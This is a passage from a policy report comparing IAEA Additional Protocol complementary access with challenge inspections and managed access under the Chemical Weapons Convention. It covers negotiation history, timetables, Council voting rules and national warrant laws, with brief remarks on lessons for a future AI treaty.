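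The wider declaration gives inspectors more to compare with other evidence. If a state reports no work on centrifuges but a scientific paper describes some, the IAEA has a reason to ask for access to resolve the inconsistency.

A state could draw the boundary of a declared site to leave out a building it doesn't want inspected. Article 2 partly addresses this by letting the IAEA ask about activities at a place outside the site if it thinks they might be connected with the work inside. The state must then make every reasonable effort to answer.

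### Where inspectors may go, and for what purpose

Articles 4 to 6 of the Additional Protocol set out where IAEA inspectors may go, for what reasons, and what they may do there. The rules become stricter as visits move away from declared nuclear material.

| Place | Permitted purpose | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | To make sure there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative |
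| Other declared places with nuclear material, such as mines and waste stores | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records of it | No alternative |
| Former nuclear facilities that the state says it has decommissioned | To confirm that they are decommissioned | The same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| Declared places without nuclear material, such as research laboratories and equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
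| Any other place the IAEA specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples and, if these do not settle the matter, look around and measure radiation | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

A state can ask for managed access at any of these places to protect secrets or ensure safety, but the arrangements must still let inspectors do their work.

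Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to check the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically". The negotiators defined neither word, and some did not understand the difference between them. Many governments felt that the agency carried out its ordinary inspections too mechanically, because it had to reach a conclusion about every material balance area whether or not there was a practical need. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that complementary access should work differently, with inspectors choosing where to go rather than working through every entry.

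Germany suggested random sampling as one way to choose which places to visit. The United States objected that random sampling was not the same as selecting places, and the final text says only that access to places with nuclear material is "on a selective basis". Random visits would have made it clear that the IAEA was not accusing anyone, but they would have prevented inspectors from concentrating on the buildings that puzzled them.

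### Notice and methods

The IAEA must normally give written notice at least 24 hours before access, stating its reasons and what the inspectors will do. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another visit, the IAEA can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA alone decides what counts as exceptional. During the negotiation, its secretariat gave the example of inspectors noticing something on site that they do not understand.

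Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48 hours' notice everywhere. The secretariat replied that in field trials inspectors had reached other places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The trials show that states can arrange access quickly, but the countries involved had volunteered, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly an unwilling state would grant access.

A day may be long enough to remove equipment from a building, but removing every trace of nuclear material is harder, so environmental sampling is very important. Inspectors can collect air, water, soil and vegetation as well as swabs from surfaces. At North Korea's plant, swabs revealed work that its operators had not mentioned.

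Article 9 provides for sampling over a wide area as well as at a particular place. In principle, wide-area sampling could help find a secret plant at an unknown location. Mexico called the idea excessive, while China said nobody had yet shown it to be feasible or effective. Under the final text, the IAEA can use wide-area sampling only after the Board has approved the technique and the procedures, and the agency has consulted the state.

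The Board must also approve other new inspection methods before the IAEA uses them at declared places. Several governments wanted each state to decide for itself, but the secretariat argued that Board approval would keep the rules more uniform. At undeclared places, the state itself must agree to any method not listed in the last row of the table.

### How far access to undeclared places reaches

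The Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to ask for access anywhere in a country, subject to several conditions. People sometimes describe it as allowing inspections "anywhere, anytime", which leaves out those conditions.

The IAEA must first have a question about the state's declaration or find an inconsistency in it. The question can be about whether the declaration is complete, and it can come from any source, which makes this condition easier to meet. South Korea proposed allowing only questions that arose from the state's own information and earlier access, but no other government supported it. The IAEA should consult the state where practical, but it alone decides whether a question exists. The committee rejected Brazil's proposed word "significant" because states could have used it to dispute requests.

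Inspectors may at first take only environmental samples at an undeclared place. If the results do not resolve the question, they may look around and measure radiation there. This will often require a second visit, because the samples have to go to a laboratory. The protocol gives inspectors no right to search the building's files or question its staff. A state that is unable to let inspectors in can propose an adjacent place or some other way to resolve the question.

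These limits would matter most for work that leaves no nuclear traces. Engineers who test ordinary explosives for a nuclear bomb, for instance, may use no nuclear material, and the protocol does not require the state to declare their workshop. The IAEA could still ask about the workshop if it had evidence of a link to undeclared nuclear activity, but inspectors might find nothing in environmental samples.

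An Additional Protocol would have helped inspectors in Iraq. At Tuwaitha, they could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings at two hours' notice, without any evidence against Iraq. At Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared, they would still have needed a reason to ask. A tip from another government could have provided one, and the IAEA would not have had to make the case for a special inspection first.

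### Who has accepted it

Concluding an Additional Protocol is voluntary, although the negotiators' changes to a few words in the foreword could imply that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must conclude one. Since nobody proposed or debated such a duty, Rosenthal and colleagues consider any obligation ambiguous at most.

The official count of states with a protocol in force was 144 in June 2025. Adding Guinea and Somalia should bring it to 146, if nothing else has changed. Growth has slowed as fewer states remain without a protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 90 NPT parties with protocols in March 2009, and the IAEA reported 141 states in March 2023.

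The states without an Additional Protocol in force matter more than their number suggests because some have multiple nuclear facilities. In March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT with more than one facility had no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By October 2024, only Mexico had brought one into force, according to NTI's inventory of IAEA protocols. Algeria and Iran had signed protocols but not brought them into force. Some governments consider comprehensive safeguards sufficient and the protocol an unnecessary burden. Egypt refuses to take on more obligations until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a zone free of nuclear weapons in the region.

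Australia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to consult the IAEA before choosing which measures to accept, but the committee dropped the proposal after China and Russia objected. The five states still promised to act with "a certain degree of parallelism", and when the Board approved the model text in May 1997, they told it which measures they would accept. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Board could not have reached consensus without those commitments.

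The United States went furthest. Clinton wrote to the Board that the country would accept the entire protocol except for "information or locations of direct national security significance". This exclusion became part of the American protocol, which entered into force only in January 2009. The United States also keeps the right to decide when and where to use managed access.

Britain and France have no such exclusion, but their protocols apply only to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China provide information about dealings with those states but give inspectors no physical access under their protocols. India, which is outside the NPT, reports only its nuclear-related exports and has not accepted complementary access.

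The treatment is unequal because the NPT allows the five nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear weapons, so secret weapons work in one of them would not breach the ban on acquiring them. Access there mainly helps the IAEA detect secret programmes elsewhere and makes the system seem fairer. An AI treaty would be different if it placed the same limits on every party. It would need to cover the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, and neither has accepted the full model protocol for its own nuclear programme.

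### The six questions applied

| Question | Special inspection | Complementary access under the model text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | The IAEA, and the Board can insist | The IAEA |
| On what ground? | The information it has is not adequate | At places with nuclear material, to make sure nothing is undeclared; at places without it, to resolve a question or inconsistency |
| To what? | Any relevant information or place | Declared sites and related places; other places for environmental sampling first |
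| How soon? | As promptly as possible after consultation, with no fixed deadline | Normally 24 hours; two hours or less for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| What may be withheld? | The IAEA and the state work out any limits | Sensitive information, if inspectors can still do their work |
| What follows refusal? | The Board can demand access, find a breach and report the state to the Security Council | The IAEA can request a special inspection or take the matter to the Board |

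Special inspections have the wider scope, but complementary access is easier to use. The IAEA can ask to see a building on a nuclear site without suspecting a violation, so the request is not an accusation and an innocent state has less reason to resist it. If the state refuses, the Director General can take the refusal to the Board as evidence. The advantage is smaller for undeclared places, because the IAEA must explain what question it wants to resolve, and the state will know that the agency doubts its declaration.

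## Access another state can demand: challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

OPCW inspectors cannot ask for access on their own initiative, as the IAEA can. Another member state has to request a challenge inspection to get them into an undeclared site that a government wants to keep closed. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to request one at "any facility or location" in another party's territory, or in any other place that party controls. The inspected party has no right to refuse. No state has ever made such a request, so the procedure has only been tried in exercises.

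### From the American draft of 1984 to the text of 1992

In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then US Vice President, presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice. The Soviet Union objected that this would allow spying. It also complained that the strictest rules applied to government-owned sites, and so would cover all of Soviet industry but few private American companies.

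In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, reversed Soviet policy and accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. The American government now had to plan for inspectors arriving at its own secret military sites at Moscow's request, so it became more cautious. In July 1991 the United States joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a slower procedure that let the host limit what inspectors saw.

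The final negotiations took place in a committee of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In October 1991 the committee's chairman, after consulting delegations, produced a four-page paper, *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (UN, 1991), as a basis for further drafting. In the finished treaty, Part X of the Verification Annex alone contains 61 paragraphs of detailed rules.

Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany became chairman in January 1992. He handled Article IX himself at first, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). In early June, twelve developing countries, including China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted their own paper on the article. Five days later, the committee gave responsibility for Article IX to Michael Weston of Britain, with Ahmad Kamal of Pakistan and Gérard Errera of France as the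 "main advocates".

Two versions of the treaty text from that summer show how little the delegates could still change. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) dates from 22 June, and a revised *Draft Convention* (1992) from 10 August. Both give the same notice, the same vote for stopping an inspection and the same deadline for letting inspectors in. The changes were in the wording:

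- In June the inspected party "shall be under the obligation to provide access". In August it "shall provide access".
- In June inspectors were to collect "evidence" of a possible breach. In August they were to collect "facts".
- In August the host could protect confidential "data" as well as confidential information.

Mexico told the committee that the chairman had tied the first change, the deletion of "be under the obligation", to leaving the Executive Council's voting rules as they were, although the two subjects were unrelated. The deletion gave the host very little, since "shall provide access" is also binding. The change from "evidence" to "facts" may matter more, because it suggests that inspectors should report what they find and leave the Council to decide whether anyone is guilty.

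Wagner defended the draft as a balance in which states would have to accept challenge inspections and open their chemical industries, but would gain security and freer trade in return. China complained of "undue emphasis on challenge inspection", which it considered too intrusive and too sudden, and said it would have to consider whether to sign. Egypt thought the Council had too little power over inspections, and regretted that the draft did not adequately reflect Egypt's proposal for preventing abuse. Neither country blocked the text, and China later joined the Convention.

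### Making the request

A state that has doubts about another can first ask it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. It does not have to, and can go straight to a challenge inspection. The request goes to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. Part X, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what it must contain:

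- the state to inspect, and the point where inspectors will enter the country
- the size and type of the site
- the provisions that the state may have broken, and the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach
- "all appropriate information" on which the suspicion rests
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send.

The same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that these rules are as binding as the articles, even though they are in an annex.

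The requesting state can provide the exact location after it files the request, as long as the Director-General can still give the inspected party 12 hours' notice. This makes it harder for a guilty government to clear the site early, even if it sits on the Council and sees the request as soon as it arrives.

The treaty sets no standard of proof. The Director-General checks that the request contains everything on the list and helps the requesting state complete it if necessary, but does not judge whether the accusation is convincing.

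Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, includes an invented case that illustrates the evidence a request might rest on. The United States suspects a chemical complex in a fictional country. An American doctor has met a worker who told her that a plant there makes "gas warfare agents", but she does not know his name. In an intercepted telephone call, two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals, including a nerve agent ingredient, needed for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night. Each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, but in the scenario the inspection goes ahead.

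### The vote to stop an inspection

Preparations for the inspection begin as soon as the request is in order. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention and three-quarters of all its members vote to stop. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in the decision.

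The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members support it, abstain or stay away. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, nine other members are enough, because those two cannot vote but still count towards the total.

In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the lawyer Masahiko Asada calls this the "red light" formula. If the Council instead had to approve an inspection by the two-thirds majority that, according to Trapp, it needs for other matters of substance, the accuser would need 28 votes in favour, and 14 members could prevent the inspection by abstaining or not turning up. Under the actual rule, nobody has to vote for the inspection, so a government that privately shares the suspicion but does not want to offend the accused state can help by not voting against it.

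The rule also means that Council members who want to stop an inspection have to show that the request is frivolous, abusive or out of scope, which Asada thinks would be difficult without a persuasive argument. If inspections needed their approval, they could say that the evidence was too weak and ask for more. Delay also favours the accuser. In Tucker's scenario, the request arrives at 7:45 a.m. and the Council meets at 1 p.m., which leaves opponents less than seven hours to collect 31 votes.

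A weak or malicious request may get through if it looks plausible. The negotiators accepted this risk and relied on other rules to limit the damage.

### The timetable

The table gives the latest time Part X allows for each step at an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General tells the inspected party where the site is |
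| 0 | The inspectors arrive and explain their mandate |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another |
| 36 | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host lets the inspectors in |
| 192 | The inspectors leave, if they entered at hour 108 and used the full 84 hours |

Inspectors have 84 consecutive hours, or three and a half days, to examine what may be a very large site, unless the host agrees to an extension.

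The 12 hours' notice is a minimum, and a real team might take much longer to arrive. Its members cannot be citizens of the accusing or the accused state. In Tucker's scenario, the OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines fly to the country from Amsterdam, each with one daily flight that has room for ten inspectors.

### Securing the exits

The host must begin recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Because it learns the location at least 12 hours before they arrive, a whole day can pass without anyone recording what leaves. After that, the host may keep the record itself until the inspectors reach the site. Asada considers this "utterly meaningless" if the host intends to hide evidence.

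Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they log, photograph and film the traffic themselves. They can inspect departing vehicles, though the host may limit what they see. They may not search people leaving the site or private passenger cars, so an employee could still carry out documents or small equipment. Before entering, the inspectors can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site.

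### The dispute over the perimeter

The requesting state proposes the boundary of the area to inspect, preferably on a map. The boundary must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different boundary, but it must enclose the whole requested area. The host can therefore make inspectors wait further away, but it cannot exclude a building in the requested area.

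If the inspectors reject the host's alternative perimeter, the host still has to bring them to it by hour 36, and the two sides can negotiate there for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes the official one. The two periods add up to the 108 hours in the table, by which time the host must let inspectors inside the area that the accuser originally named, whichever perimeter is official.

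Including the 12 hours' notice, the host has about 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Asada quotes an arms control expert who thinks this is acceptable, because making chemical weapons leaves traces that detectors can find in the equipment even after thorough cleaning. This argument is reasonable for a factory, provided the inspectors reach the right equipment. It is weaker for a store of sealed munitions, which a government could drive away before anyone starts recording the traffic.

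The answer also depends on the quantity of chemical the inspectors are looking for. According to Asada, the negotiators are said to have considered about one tonne the smallest militarily significant violation. A terrorist group, or a state supplying one, would need far less and would have less to clean up.

An AI treaty could not safely copy this timetable. Someone can delete or move model weights in much less than five days, and it is unclear what evidence inspectors could look for in place of chemical traces.

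Inspectors get into most declared facilities much sooner. The host must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country, and the briefing there may last no more than three hours, so they should be inside within 27 hours of arriving. Access is slowest at undeclared sites, although these are the main reason for having challenge inspections. There, the OPCW has no earlier declaration or agreement to work from, and the host may have secrets to protect that are unrelated to chemical weapons.

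### Military bases abroad

Article IX covers places that a state controls outside its own territory. In 1992 Cuba told the negotiators that the Convention would have to take account of one such place, the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. According to Tucker, by 2002 Cuba had accused the United States of violating the Convention there. Asada concludes that Cuba could itself request an inspection of the base. The United States would have to accept the inspection, and Cuba, as the host country, would have to help the inspectors.

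The right to a challenge inspection is weaker at a base in a country that has not joined the Convention, because that country never agreed to admit inspectors. The state that owns the base must take "all necessary measures" to get them in. If it can show that it took those measures and still could not get them in, it has probably not broken the treaty.

### Espionage, harassment and search warrants

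Opponents of challenge inspection worried most about spying. Article IX of the draft already gave the host the right to protect "sensitive installations", and Part X listed ways to do so through managed access, so China exaggerated when it said in August 1992 that the draft lacked measures to protect secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors may document only facts related to the suspected breach, and must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the accusation.

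British officials tested challenge inspection by holding trial inspections at their own government's facilities. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access. The trials weaken the claim that inspection and military secrecy are incompatible, although a government that volunteers for an exercise has a strong incentive to make it succeed.

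The accusing state's observer could also be a spy. The host can refuse the person proposed. It should normally agree, though, and the inspectors must mention any refusal in their final report. An observer who comes can make recommendations to the inspectors and talk to the accusing state's embassy, but sees only what the host allows.

Several governments also feared that a hostile state might harass a rival with repeated accusations, to embarrass it or disrupt its industry. Article IX requires states to "refrain from unfounded inspection requests", and the vote to stop an inspection is meant to block the worst of these. Part X adds the 84-hour limit and forbids exit checks that unreasonably hamper normal work at the site.

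However, the negotiators did not limit the number of challenge inspections that a state can request or receive. By contrast, a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals can receive at most two routine inspections a year. A quota on challenge inspections would have reduced the risk of harassment, but it would also have let a cheating government know when it was safe from further inspections.

The penalty for abuse is mild. If the Council finds that a state has misused the right to request an inspection, it must consider whether that state should pay any of the inspection's costs. China had wanted abusers to pay and complained that the draft did not require it. Many governments could easily afford the bill, so the embarrassment of making a false accusation would probably deter them more than the cost.

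The third objection concerned national constitutions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, prohibits unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". Paragraph 41 of Part X therefore requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. A state may not use this clause to conceal a breach. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. The Additional Protocol used this formula again five years later.

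A company that owns the site might still refuse to open it without a warrant, and a judge might want more evidence than the accusing government is willing to share. But the long timetable gives officials a few days to go to court.

### The report and what follows

The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The inspected party receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the Technical Secretariat. The final version is due within 30 days and goes to every party to the Convention.

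In their report, the inspectors set out the facts and assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. A government that keeps them out of a building can therefore expect all the other members to learn about it. The inspectors do not say whether the state has broken the Convention. Trapp notes that the Council must review the report and address any concerns about non-compliance.

Challenge inspection is better at gathering facts than at getting governments to act on them. An accuser can get an inspection if as few as 11 Executive Council members decline to oppose it, but a finding against the inspected state takes 28 votes if it needs the usual two-thirds majority.

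### The six questions applied

| Question | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | Any other party to the Convention |
| On what ground? | A concern about possible non-compliance, with the information behind it |
| To what? | Any place in the inspected party's territory or under its control |
| How soon? | At least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, and entry to an undeclared site within 108 hours afterwards |
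| What may be withheld? | Sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons, if the host makes every reasonable effort to show that they are unrelated |
| What follows refusal? | The Council can ask the state to put matters right, and the Conference can restrict its rights or recommend collective measures; either can refer a grave case to the United Nations |

### An accusing state or an inspectorate

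OPCW staff who notice something suspicious during a routine visit cannot turn the visit into a challenge inspection. If the state does not resolve their doubts, the Technical Secretariat must inform the Council, and a government then has to decide whether to request one.

Leaving the decision to governments helps when they know more than the inspectors. Under a rule like Article IX, a government that suspected Iraq's site at Tarmiya before the 1991 war could have demanded an inspection without first persuading an international official that its intelligence was good enough. Wagner made a similar point in 1992, when he said that a challenge inspection turns one state's suspicion of another into a task for all the parties.

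The request is still an open accusation. Tucker expected governments to weigh the political consequences, the need to protect their intelligence sources and the risk that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The requesting government always has to name a possible breach, whereas the IAEA can ask to see a building on a nuclear site without naming one.

An inspectorate may hesitate to demand an inspection because it lacks intelligence or political support, and a government may hesitate because it has other interests in its relationship with the country it suspects. A new treaty could give both the right to demand inspections, so that a site would escape inspection only if neither was willing to ask.

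## Managed access: how inspectors are let in without seeing everything

A site that an inspectorate or a rival government asks to visit may hold secrets unrelated to the suspected breach, such as a drug company's recipes or details of an air force's radar. Under managed access, the host admits the inspectors but limits what they see, and must then find another way to answer their question.

Managed access differs from refusal because the host must offer an alternative when it restricts access. Under Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host and the inspectors negotiate the extent and nature of access to each place, but they do not negotiate whether the inspection will happen. A government that closes a laboratory and offers no alternative has therefore refused access.

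Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable, and must consider any changes the host suggests to their plan. The host, in turn, has "the right and the obligation" under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

### The techniques and what they cost

Part X names seven protective measures, two of which are forms of shrouding. The list is not exhaustive, so a host can propose others.

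| Measure | What it protects | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Plans, contracts, research notes | Records that might confirm or contradict the host's account |
| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment, including computers | The design and settings of a machine | The ability to tell whether the object is what the host says it is |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Process data, such as temperatures and flow rates | A direct view of what the plant is making |
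| Testing samples only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products | The formulas of unrelated products | Any sign of a weapon that is not on the schedules |
| Letting inspectors choose only some of the buildings or rooms | Most of a sensitive site | Knowledge of the rooms they did not choose |
| Admitting only individual inspectors, in exceptional cases | Secrets that more witnesses might spread | The expertise of the rest of the team |

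The host can restore some of the inspectors' lost certainty by lifting part of a shroud or letting them look into a room from the doorway. Another treaty, on conventional forces in Europe, takes a similar approach to armoured vehicles that look like troop carriers but are not. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors can have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, while the host keeps sensitive equipment covered. They only need to establish that the vehicle cannot carry an infantry squad, which they can do even if a radio is shrouded.

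Limits on sample analysis can do more damage. A test restricted to scheduled chemicals could have missed a Novichok before 2020, and would still miss chlorine. The inspectors' portable equipment can also miss a scheduled chemical that is not in the OPCW's database, as Smithson's *Still Rudderless* pointed out two years after the Convention entered into force. A positive result might mean either a finished agent or an ingredient with legitimate uses. A full laboratory analysis can settle both questions, but it may also reveal unrelated formulas that the host wanted to protect.

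### Choosing rooms at random

The cost of inspecting only some rooms is easier to calculate. Suppose a site has 100 similar rooms, the inspectors may open *n* of them, and they will recognise a prohibited room as soon as they enter it. If *k* rooms are prohibited, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(100 − k, n) / C(100, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* rooms from *a*. With a single prohibited room, the formula reduces to *n*/100.

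| Rooms opened | One prohibited room | Two prohibited rooms | Five prohibited rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 30 | 30% | 51% | 84% |
| 60 | 60% | 84% | 99% |

Random selection therefore works much better against a production line spread over several rooms than against a single store of munitions.

Finding nothing in the rooms inspected is weaker evidence of compliance than it may seem. Suppose that before the visit there was an even chance that a site with 100 rooms had one prohibited room. If inspectors open 30 rooms at random and find nothing, the probability that the site has a prohibited room falls only to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). After 60 rooms it is still 29%.

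Inspectors may do better than this, because Part X lets them select buildings "of their choice" and does not require random selection. If a reliable tip narrows the search to 20 rooms and they can open 10, their chance of finding the right one rises from 10% to 50%. However, if shrouds inside the rooms would hide the evidence half of the time, a 30% chance falls to 15%. The host must also not learn which rooms they have chosen in time to move anything.

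### Trial inspections

Britain tried out managed access before the Convention existed. In a written answer in Hansard (1990), the defence minister Archie Hamilton said that officials had recently completed six practice challenge inspections at government-owned facilities over two years. They wanted to learn whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the negotiations in Geneva. That July, the government submitted a 25-page analysis of the results to the negotiations, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). The trials probably influenced Britain's support, a year later, for letting hosts limit what inspectors saw.

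The British found that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the site was carefully prepared. Walker, the Foreign Office official who reported this to Tucker's workshop, also said that hosts should be as open as possible wherever they have no secrets to protect, because this makes them more credible to the inspectors. But he said that when hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors grew suspicious and felt that their hosts were leading them. He added that hosts who did not know the answer to a question did better to find out than to guess.

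Walker advised inspectors to corroborate whatever the host told them, follow audit trails and ask about anomalies. Records that a site already keeps under domestic law can help with this. Because records can make up for some of what a shroud hides, removing papers from offices is a more serious restriction than it first appears.

These exercises tested whether an innocent host could show its innocence without giving away secrets. They provide much less evidence about how often a guilty host would escape detection. Tucker lists seven other countries that had held trials by 2002: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. All the trials used teams of roughly ten people, and a large military or industrial site might need many more inspectors.

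During the negotiation of the Additional Protocol, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, the US delegation said that managed access had worked in arms control agreements and in bilateral inspections with the former Soviet Union, giving each side enough assurance about compliance while protecting sensitive information. For private industry, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1993 that a trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing for inspections.

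Real inspections in the United States went less smoothly. According to Smithson, American officials refused to let OPCW inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent at declared storage sites, citing health and safety. Privately, officials admitted that weighing would expose errors in the American declaration, which assumed that every container was filled to its nominal level. The inspectors instead had to estimate the contents with ultrasound, a method that a cheating state could defeat by replacing some of the agent with water. Smithson relies partly on anonymous interviews, but if the account is right, the United States used a legitimate ground for limiting access in order to avoid embarrassment, and the alternative it offered was worse than weighing.

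### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had a limited form of managed access under its older agreements. A state could ask the agency to draw a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measured what went in and out without studying the process itself. The Additional Protocol opened many more places to inspectors, so its negotiators wrote a separate article on managed access.

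Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access for three reasons:

- to prevent the spread of information that could help others to make nuclear weapons
- to meet requirements for safety or physical protection, meaning protection against threats such as theft and sabotage
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The first reason supports the treaty's purpose, because an inspector who studied a centrifuge closely might learn how to build one. Germany, which had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep centrifuge technology secret, wanted managed access to be mandatory. The IAEA's secretariat replied that states should not have to use it.

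Several governments wanted broader grounds for managed access, such as national security or the protection of classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything it liked as classified, and the committee left both terms out of the Additional Protocol. The CWC is more favorable to the host state, since Part X expressly allows measures to protect national security.

Article 7 also gives inspectors a stronger position if the two sides disagree. The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but the limits on access may not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece proposed adding that the agency decides what is necessary, but the chairman thought this redundant because the delegates already understood it that way. Under Part X, by contrast, inspectors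 and host negotiate the limits. If they cannot agree, the inspectors can report the lack of access but cannot overrule the host.

The phrase "credible assurance" was a compromise. The secretariat's draft referred to determining the absence of undeclared activities, and Germany argued that nobody can establish the absence of something. The secretariat replied that it claimed to be able to do so only at a specific location, not for a whole country.

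A state may tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need managed access. South Africa thought it would be almost impossible to keep this information up to date for every building, but the secretariat reported that states had done so easily in field trials and that it had helped to avoid surprises. The United States prepared a separate arrangement that lists some of the protective measures it intends to use, according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Such preparation matters because the negotiators did not explain how to agree on limits for a building that inspectors can ask to enter at two hours' notice. A state that raised its concerns only when the inspectors arrived could use the discussion to delay them.

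Managed access differs from the national security exclusion in the American protocol. This kind of exclusion allows some states to refuse safeguards measures altogether at certain locations, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*.

### Warrants and other national laws

A treaty binds the state, but private owners control many of the buildings inspectors might want to enter. National law determines what those owners must accept. Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, an official authorisation gives the inspection team the same rights of "access, entry and unobstructed inspection" that it has under the Verification Annex.

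American law adds several steps. They appear in the US Code's *Inspections* and in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as they stood in April 2026. For a challenge inspection of a private site:

1. Once the OPCW has notified it, the US government sends the owner a notice, which includes the accusing state's evidence or reasons where appropriate.
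2. The owner has four hours to respond, and may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner does not consent, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause.
4. The inspection then takes place on the terms of the warrant.

Routine inspections need only an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the Convention is in force, the plant is subject to inspection and the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, the judge needs evidence of a probable violation. Because the Convention sets no standard of proof, a request could satisfy the OPCW and still fail in an American court. Evidence like that in Tucker's scenario might not persuade a judge.

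The warrant requirement is fairly easy to defend under the Convention because Part X has a clause on constitutional obligations. If a judge refused the warrant, the United States would still have to offer the inspectors an alternative.

Two other provisions of the American law are harder to reconcile with the treaty. One allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The other forbids sending samples to any laboratory outside the country.

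Smithson argues that the first provision negates the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere in the United States. Some officials in the Clinton administration called it standard language that would protect the country against frivolous requests, while others said that no President would use it. Smithson answers that the Convention already has safeguards against abuse, and that even an unused power invites other states to copy it. The text of Part X supports this criticism, because it lets a host protect national security while giving access, but not by denying access completely. Still, the United States would break its obligation only when a President used the power to turn away a valid challenge inspection, and nobody has yet requested one.

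Even if the President allowed an inspection, the ban on exporting samples would force inspectors to rely on their portable equipment or on analysis inside the United States, and other governments might doubt that an American laboratory was impartial about an American sample. Officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory. Smithson thought this unlikely to work, because the laboratory had no OPCW accreditation and the member states would have to approve it as inspection equipment. Many of those states had already supported restrictions on the inspectors' existing instruments.

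There is some evidence that states copy each other's restrictions. Smithson reports that Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments against tagging and sampling munitions almost word for word, and that India objected to weighing equipment. These disputes concerned conduct during routine inspections, not legislation, and Smithson acknowledges that India could have learned of the American position in other ways.

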